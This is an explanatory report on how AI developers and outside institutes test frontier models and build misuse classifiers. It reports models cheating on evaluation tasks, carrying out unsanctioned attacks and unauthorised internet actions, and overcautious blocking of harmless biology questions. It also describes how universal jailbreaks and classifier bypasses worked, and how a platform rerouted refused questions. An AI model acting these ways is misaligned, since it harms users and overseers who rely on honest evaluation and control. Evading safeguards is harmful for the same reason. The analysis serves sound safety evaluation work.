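Developers care so much about speed because faster teams can test and fix a model more times before release. Suppose a company plans to release a model in 42 days, and each round consists of testing a checkpoint, reporting a problem, changing the training or the safeguards, and preparing a new version. The company can complete 4 rounds if each takes 10 days, or 21 if each takes 2 days. If a serious problem first appears 7 days before release, a team with 10-day rounds can't finish even one in time, while a team with 2-day rounds can finish 3.

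In the slow case, an outside expert might spend 8 of the 10 days waiting. The expert may need a new or extended contract, permission to see confidential data, and a secure way to use the model. An employee goes through these steps once, on joining, and can then test a new checkpoint the day it appears. An employee can also explain a result to the people training the model without first checking which parts are confidential.

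Some testing is this fast, especially in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without their help, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release. It did so in another 12 hours, bringing the model's total time to 41 hours.

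Employing the expert speeds up iteration much less when the test itself is slow. Suppose that running a trial with human volunteers and acting on its results takes 20 days, and that arranging access adds another 8. Employing the expert cuts the round from 28 days to 20, so the company completes 2 rounds in its 42 days instead of 1. Laboratory trials can last for weeks, whoever employs the person running them. OpenAI is treating Astra as High risk in biology as a precaution and notes that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion, so it released the model before the slowest and most realistic evidence was complete.

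Slow tests also tend to produce results for an outdated model. In Anthropic's trial of bioweapons planning, the volunteers helped by Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released with Opus 4, used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic was planning further tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

A company also cannot get around government secrecy by hiring staff. At the time of Opus 4, Anthropic did not test its models for nuclear risks itself. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested them under a partnership that began in February 2024. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gave Anthropic only high-level scores and guidance, so the outside testers had better access than Anthropic's own staff.

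Additional rounds also bring diminishing returns. If each round removes half of the remaining faults that the tests can detect, 4 rounds leave one in 16 of those faults and 8 rounds leave one in 256, so the last dozen of the 21 rounds remove very few. Faults that the tests can't detect remain after all 21 rounds.

### Knowing the previous model

A tester who finds a new model impressive can't tell whether the danger has grown unless they have also tested its predecessors. When biologists rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a catastrophic weapon, those who had also tested Claude Mythos 5 judged the new model no more helpful than the old one.

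Experienced testers also learn how far to trust each test. In 2026 Anthropic updated the software for its virology troubleshooting exam. Claude Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 0.56 on the old version. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so their ranking reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider such differences meaningful, but someone who had seen only one set of scores might have concluded that one model was better at virology.

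Some of this knowledge can be stored in files. Anthropic's automated checks on Opus 4's behaviour used a list of 207 instructions that it runs on each new generation of models. OpenAI keeps the tricks that got past earlier models and tries them again on new ones. People who take over the testing can inherit a list like this, but probably not the sense of which results to distrust.

But none of this requires the experts to be employees. Several of the outside partners who tested Opus 4 told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before, which they could notice only because they had tested the earlier ones. An outside group that works for several developers also knows how a rival's model handles the same question, which employees usually don't. And employees leave even permanent posts, as the history of OpenAI's Preparedness team shows. The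 premise therefore seems true, but it supports long working relationships of any kind.

### Could outsiders have the same access?

Outsiders already get much of the access that is said to be hard to share. Under agreements announced in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. CAISI, then under another name, and UK AISI jointly tested Opus 4 before its launch, and Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of its internal capabilities report. Anthropic now also offers some outside evaluators versions of a model with and without training against harmful behaviour.

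Astra is a harder case because a leak could be so damaging, but OpenAI still gave a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only checkpoint to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks. It also had Irregular, a security company, test the model's hacking abilities. A developer that can arrange this for a model it rates Critical can't plausibly claim that early access for outsiders is impossible, though it does take effort and money and adds a security risk.

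Outside testers are more likely than internal teams to miss later versions of a model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined one early snapshot of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. Anthropic had noticed similar problems itself and went on to reduce them. Apollo did not take part in the later rounds, so Anthropic had no Apollo results for the finished model. It relied on its own tests of similar situations to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. This gap was avoidable even with an outside tester, since Anthropic could have paid for a second test, though that would have taken some time.

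In practice, employees and outside groups divide the work. Outside groups, including SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the science contractor Signature Science, largely supplied the tests of Opus 4's biological abilities. Once an outside group has written an automated test, employees can run it on every new checkpoint without another contract. For chemical weapons, Anthropic had no internal tests in 2025 and relied on the British and American institutes' analysis. In this early case, employing its own testers sped up the company's work mainly in the fields where it had staff and automated tests.

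The four premises support continuous access for someone who knows the field and can reach the people training the model. A contractor on a two-year placement could have that too, but a permanent job is the simplest way to provide it and may also be the cheapest for a company that releases several models a year.

### Faster tests and shorter tests

A company can use its employees' speed to run more rounds of testing or to release the model sooner. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time that staff and outside groups had for testing its most powerful models from months to days. GPT-4's testers had about six months, and one recalled that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Former employees also objected that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the versions it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient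 and that the checkpoints were essentially identical to the released models.

Automation is a reasonable answer for some tests. The virology exam that OpenAI gave Astra has 322 questions, and a computer can run them on a new checkpoint overnight. But automation does little to speed up the discovery of an ability that nobody thought to test for, which seems to be what took two months with GPT-4. The reply about checkpoints is harder to judge from outside. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Opus 4 behaved very differently from the finished model, which suggests that the strength of this reply depends on how late the checkpoint is.

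Since then, OpenAI has sometimes accepted delays. Besides delaying Astra, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. It restarted one large training run only on 28 August 2026, once new safety and security requirements were in place. These delays followed a public incident as well as alarming test results, so they don't show how long the company would wait over a less alarming finding that stayed private. They also don't show whether testers now have enough time with an ordinary model.

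Short tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. OpenAI needed only a few days to conclude that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, because a few successful attacks are strong evidence that a model can attack. When a few attempts fail, a more patient tester might still have succeeded. The complaint about shortened testing is therefore most serious when a developer declares a model safe. For Opus 4, Deloitte's specialists spent three days checking whether the model could help with known biological weapons, and a single outside expert spent two days on whether it could help with new ones. Anthropic described the model as still far from being able to give substantial help to a state weapons programme, a conclusion that two days of testing would have supported only weakly without the several other kinds of evidence it had.

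### Testers who help the model to pass

Close contact between testers and trainers can also weaken the tests. If testers share their prompts with the people training the model, the next version may learn to handle only those prompts. When training Opus 4, Anthropic used a small number of prompts from its automated behaviour checks to reduce some of the worrying behaviour those checks had found. It did not think this had much effect on the final results, because the prompts were few and the automated tester changes its approach as it runs. As a precaution, it added new instructions that approached the same behaviour from other angles.

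More rounds also give worthless fixes more chances to pass the test by luck. Suppose each worthless fix has a 5% chance of passing, and the team tries a new one every round until one passes. The chance that one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, over 4 rounds and 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%, over 21 rounds. A real team would do better, because it would repeat surprising results and learn from its failures. But the fast team in the earlier example still has many more chances to accept a worthless fix, and it will feel more confident at the end because it has done so much testing.

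The usual remedy is to keep some tests away from the trainers. OpenAI uses automated attackers to train its models to resist tricks. In its fixed set of attacks on Astra, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in the training. OpenAI took a similar approach to a contaminated cyber test. Astra had scored 100% on it, but in at least one case it had failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another published flaw. OpenAI built a new set of 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

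Readers need to know which tests a developer kept separate from training. OpenAI set traps for Astra based on the hardest tasks from the exercise in which its models had attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. That result is much less impressive if Astra had trained on anything similar. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to explain how the traps related to the model's training and which evaluations it had built afterwards. It also warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

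## What outside testers still find

UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra for this kind of misbehaviour before its release, and ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI. In OpenAI's traps, Sol had often gone for the forbidden targets and Astra never had. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did. Both results may be correct, since the scenarios were different. UK AISI used language models to simulate its scenarios and switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra was the better behaved of the two.

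A developer's permanent testers have better access than outsiders and can test more often. Whether the developer still needs outsiders depends on what they find after its own staff have tested. Outsiders sometimes confirm the company's conclusion and sometimes find a fault that the staff missed. They may also disagree with the company about how serious a known fault is, and in June 2026 a disagreement of this kind led to two of Anthropic's models being withdrawn from the market.

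### Confirming a "Critical" rating

A model can earn OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber risk by finding and exploiting unknown flaws. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. Outside evidence that Astra could do this was thin at first. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular judged that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

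UK AISI published stronger evidence on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. UK AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find an unintended way in.

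| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen a model do in its networks before. UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. They also fit OpenAI's lower rating of High for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

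A real attack would be harder. For the test, UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get into one. UK AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version. It also thinks the models can probably do more than they showed.

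OpenAI's staff had reached their verdict on GPT-6 Astra by September from preliminary evidence, and UK AISI's test suggests they were right to be cautious. An outside check matters more when a developer has ruled that a model is not dangerous, because a mistake could then put a dangerous model on sale. Outside testers have also confirmed a few such rulings. For example, METR, an organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks, tested Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research.

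METR had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the test tasks so often that METR did not trust its main measurement. METR relied instead on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR's conclusion matched OpenAI's but depended partly on information from OpenAI, so it was a less independent check than Zero Energy.

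### Jailbreaks that survived in-house testing

The faults outsiders have found are most often in safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Needing a new trick for every exchange makes the attack slow and expensive, and a universal jailbreak removes that need.

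Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Using the best jailbreak found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking test with safeguards running, compared with about 83% without them. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards until the model solved none of the tasks with that jailbreak. Four private red-teaming companies also tested the system for over a month, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before launch.

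UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but UK AISI expects more testing would find similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on its other defences and continued testing.

OpenAI's staff already knew that their cyber defences had gaps, though apparently not these particular ones. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, their monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of the dangerous cyber cases.

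Much the same happened with the previous model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given UK AISI to try. Specialists developed it in six hours, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem then prevented UK AISI from checking OpenAI's fix. OpenAI retries old jailbreaks on each new model, so those are unlikely to return unnoticed, but the experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that fixing individual jailbreaks leaves much of the underlying weakness in place.

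The collaboration had started with biology. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI specialists in red-teaming and biosecurity attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. OpenAI says the two teams met about once a week. That is close to the pace of an in-house team, and it shows that outsiders can help repair safeguards as well as inspect the finished product.

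Anthropic had a better result with Claude Fable 5. Both employees and outsiders red-teamed its cyber safeguards, according to the system card. Three weeks after the launch in June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. But the public had been able to use Fable for only about three days by then, and part of the robustness came from Anthropic making the safeguards so strict that they blocked many harmless requests.

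Outside testing can also cause problems. During a UK AISI exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions on the open internet while looking for a way into a simulated network. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the model what it could and could not do online, and UK AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. UK AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy. A developer that gives a dangerous model to several outside groups has to trust each group's precautions.

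### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use, while the less restricted Mythos went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable's cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers, still found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

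Amazon took its report to US officials on the evening of 11 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called the administration. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When they failed, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

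The government regarded the bypass as a threat to national security. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes of the order. Anthropic complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the concern (Fortune, 2026).

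Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but considered it minor. When it gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also expected small breaches and had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. It believed Amazon had reached only this safety margin and had obtained routine defensive work.

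Some outside specialists agreed. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

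The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the specific results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because a few examples show only the minimum a bypass can do. Officials could reasonably worry about that for a few days, but it is harder to see why it justified what a source at Anthropic described as a 90-minute deadline, with no further details of the threat. The government later ran its own tests, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, but the official's account does not include the results.

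Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier. The same official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency found the company's first changes inadequate and that Anthropic then made more. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its account, and says that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but did not yet stop this bypass well enough. The finished classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

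The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had repaired the fault but still maintained that it had been minor. It had a similar argument with an independent hacker, who claimed a jailbreak shortly after Fable's launch. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

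To make such arguments easier to settle, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how much capability it gives a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on added capability. But Anthropic and the government disagreed after seeing the same report, and they could disagree just as easily about a score. A common scale will help most if someone other than the developer does the scoring.

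### What outside discoveries reveal about the staff

Outside testers clearly find faults that employees miss, even at companies that employ many testers. It is much harder to judge the employees from these cases, because developers rarely publish what their staff caught first. Suppose a model starts with 100 faults. If the staff find and repair 90 and outsiders find 5 of the remaining 10, the public hears about 5 outside discoveries. The public hears about the same number if the staff find and repair only 10 and outsiders find 5 of the remaining 90.

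Developers have published few examples of problems that their own teams caught. These include the jailbreak that OpenAI cut from 10% to zero and the faults that Anthropic described in early versions of Opus 4. Outsiders can't easily establish what else in-house teams have found. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal testing software.

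A developer could roughly estimate how many faults remain undiscovered by letting staff and outsiders search the same version before anyone repairs it. Suppose the staff find 40 faults, the outsiders find 20, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The staff found half of the outsiders' faults, which suggests that they find about half of all faults, so the total would be around 80. Together the two groups have found 50, so about 30 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate depends on the groups searching independently. If they use similar methods, their lists will overlap more and the developer will underestimate how many faults remain.

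In practice, outside testers don't search independently, because the developers' employees help extensively to prepare the tests. OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its rules for GPT-5.6, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The private red teams got much of the same information, and many of them had worked on earlier launches and already knew how OpenAI classified dangerous requests. OpenAI also showed trusted outsiders its unpublished scenarios for new biological threats, and used their feedback to develop six new tests of its defences.

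In-house teams can fairly claim some of the credit for what outsiders find with this help. Without it, an ordinary criminal might take far longer to develop a jailbreak that UK AISI developed in hours. But OpenAI's employees had the same information and more time, so privileged access doesn't explain why they apparently missed jailbreaks that UK AISI found. A more likely explanation is that UK AISI's specialists tried different things.

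Outside testers lose some of their advantage if they use the company's threat model and its list of malicious requests, because they will tend to overlook whatever the staff left out. UK AISI reduced this problem with Zero Energy by building the network with SpecterOps instead of OpenAI, but it still needed a version of each model with the cyber safeguards switched off.

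## Drawing the line in live use: rules and classifiers for dual-use knowledge

UK AISI could test Astra without its cyber safeguards because OpenAI knew who was asking and why. Most customers can't get that kind of access, and a developer has to decide within seconds how much to tell people it knows almost nothing about. Its domain experts make most of those decisions in advance, by writing rules and helping to train the classifiers that apply them. Developers can also try to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, but they still need rules and classifiers to control how people use any dangerous knowledge the model learns anyway.

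### The same question from two people

A vaccine laboratory and an attacker can send a model exactly the same question. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A ban on questions about growing viruses or isolating toxins would obstruct both projects, but without one the model would help attackers as readily as scientists.

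A user's explanation doesn't establish whether a request is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, because competent ones describe their work as ordinary research. Some users may even believe that description. Most of the thousands of scientists who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

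A virologist can greatly reduce the number of requests that are hard to judge. How a virus enters a cell is textbook material, and a model can explain it to anyone. Very few people need help choosing mutations that would let a bird virus spread between mammals, and the virologist knows which innocent-sounding questions amount to the same request. But nobody can tell from the words alone whether the person asking is dangerous, so even an expertly written rule will turn away some legitimate researchers and let some attackers through.

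### From a written rule to a blocked answer

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it turns such rules into software. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a plain-language taxonomy of forbidden and permitted content. Its example for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, but permits lists of common medicines, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The permitted list is essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to flag anything on the subject.

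A helpful-only model then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden request in French or in code. Because each example gets its label from the rule that prompted it, an expert can change thousands of examples by adding one line to the constitution, but a badly drafted line affects just as many. Hand-labelled examples are most useful where the rules are ambiguous, as with the veterinary questions in Maya's story.

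Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's message. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each word or part of a word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set level, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic chose that blocking level by trying many settings and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. For instance, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate in ordinary conversations with several exchanges. Engineers can find the best setting within such a limit, but the company has to set the limit by deciding how many innocent customers it is willing to turn away. After release, reviewers examine some of the flagged conversations and report the mistakes they find to the people who write the rules.

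The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it far too strict to sell. It was also very hard to beat. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

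A later version, trained on the chemical weapons rules with a much longer permitted list, came closer to a usable product. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on general traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured that increase on 5,000 conversations, so it is based on about 19 extra refusals. The figure also understates the effect on chemists, because refusals rose more on chemistry questions, which most customers never ask.

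The most successful attackers of the prototype mostly avoided requests that looked like attacks. Some reworded a question about a toxin as a question about an ordinary protein, or asked for very long answers that happened to cover some of the points on the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues think these attackers exploited the marking more than the classifiers, and they are probably right that many of the answers would have been of little use to a criminal. But a classifier strict enough to block the reworded question would also block a biochemist who asked it for legitimate work.

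### A cheaper successor

Anthropic's staff later found two better ways around the system. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and tell the model to assemble them. Or they could have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that never saw the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the question and the answer together. Attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt, but it cost 50% more to run.

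To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a much simpler first filter, called a probe. It applies a formula to numbers the model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the combination would have refused 0.05% of requests. It needed 3.5% of the computing power of the system it replaced. If the old system added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds about 1%. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, people found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

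Other developers also start with a check that takes little computing power and follow it with a more careful one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, whose first layer ruled out most of the picture with little computation.

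### Ten harmful conversations in ten million

A second stage is also useful because attackers are so rare. Suppose customers have 10 million conversations about biology with a model, and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9.5 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company that banned every flagged account would ban roughly a thousand innocent people for each attacker.

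Now suppose a second, independent classifier checks everything the first one flagged. It sends a reviewer 1% of the false alarms and 95% of the harmful conversations, which is about 100 false alarms and 9 harmful conversations. At ten minutes each, the reviewer can read them all in about 18 hours.

| What reaches the next step | Harmless conversations | Harmful conversations | Share that is harmful |
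|---|---|---|---|
| After the first classifier | About 10,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| After both classifiers | About 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 |
| After both, with a wider forbidden category | About 90,300 | 13.5 | 1 in 6,700 |

The improvement from the second stage depends on its errors being independent of the first stage's. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 false alarms come from veterinary students whose questions also trigger the second classifier. About 2,080 false alarms then remain instead of 100. In Anthropic's system, the probe and the larger classifier were trained on the same kind of examples, which makes shared mistakes more likely. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted jailbreaks, the probe and a separate classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did, so the probe's errors are partly independent. The probe's score also carries slightly more than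 half the weight in the final decision, which improved accuracy in tests but makes the second stage less independent of the first. A human reviewer is more independent than either because the reviewer can look at the account's history and the user's institution.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the company extends the forbidden category from direct help with weapons to all professional research on dangerous viruses. This brings in another 100,000 conversations, 5 of them harmful. The first classifier flags 95% of these, and the second passes on 95% of what it receives. Reviewers would get about 90,000 conversations, or more than seven years of full-time work, and would find 4 or 5 more attackers. More accurate classifiers would not help, because the extra flags correctly identify forbidden content. The company would have to block most of these conversations without reviewing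 them.

That might still be the right decision. Frustrating tens of thousands of virologists is justified if the model's help could let one of those attackers start a pandemic, but if the attacker could find the same help in a library, the company would be obstructing science with no safety benefit. The choice depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, so the people who write the rules need the results of the capability evaluations.

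The 5% that a classifier misses may matter less than it seems, because building a weapon takes many steps. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers in full is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker with a universal jailbreak.

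### Biologists' complaints and the August 2026 change

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all questions about biology. A less capable Opus model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, answered them instead. The company had promoted Fable as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting.

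Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration. Its tests suggested that Fable could give an attacker abilities unavailable anywhere else, and its classifier could not yet separate dangerous biology from other biology. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers.

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the limits. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped students, doctors, nurses, and people asking about symptoms or laboratory results.

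By Anthropic's revised standard, about six in seven of the blocked requests had been harmless, and the critics were largely right about everyday questions. The 85% figure doesn't show whether more dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it has not published how often it does so.

Professional biologists gained much less. Fable continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced a special plan for academic laboratories, but it still limited biologists and chemists to Opus models. Anthropic's own staff had no such limit. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results that staff obtained partly with Mythos, when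 customers could not use the company's most capable model for life science research. A company has good reason to trust employees it has vetted more than strangers, but a university biologist could fairly object that Anthropic had not yet offered a way to earn the same trust.

### Vetted access

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals versions of its models with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security teams. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the model of that name. The public gets the more restricted version, Claude Fable 5.2.

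OpenAI is moving in the same direction. It chooses which institutions may use its more capable biological systems, and it has a model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, that is separate from the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra.

Vetting adds information that a classifier lacks. In the last row of the table, suppose that nine-tenths of the legitimate researchers move to verified accounts and that none of the attackers manage to. Reviewers would then face about 9,100 harmless conversations instead of 90,300, and the same number of attackers as before. The company could then keep the wide category for everyone else.

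Vetting can fail to keep attackers out, because a respected laboratory can employ a dangerous person and criminals can steal a verified account. It also favours large, well-known institutions, which can prove what they do more easily than a small company or a university in a poor country.

For these reasons Anthropic also wants to monitor vetted customers, so by default it stores conversations with Mythos models for 30 days. Security companies often refuse such storage because their conversations describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run its automated checks on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible security customers that already had a no-storage agreement with Anthropic can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. This is a reasonable concession to customers with real secrets, but Anthropic will have much less evidence to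 investigate if someone misuses one of their accounts.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report contains the best public evidence of how a developer draws the line in practice. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. It withheld the scientists' names and countries, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm.

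| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and escape immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher to weaker models | Mostly clerical help with data and study design |
| Genes that help relatives of smallpox escape immunity | Let the work through | A complete grant application in about an hour |
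| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Let most of it through | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Let most of it through | Research help and deliberately vague progress reports |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked every exchange about the grant application, and a company relying only on software might have done nothing more. Anthropic's reviewers investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model.

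Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that steered sensitive questions away from Claude, because the operator presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit later documents that emphasised what the altered virus had lost rather than what it had gained. In both cases, the user had found a way to describe the work that the rules allowed.

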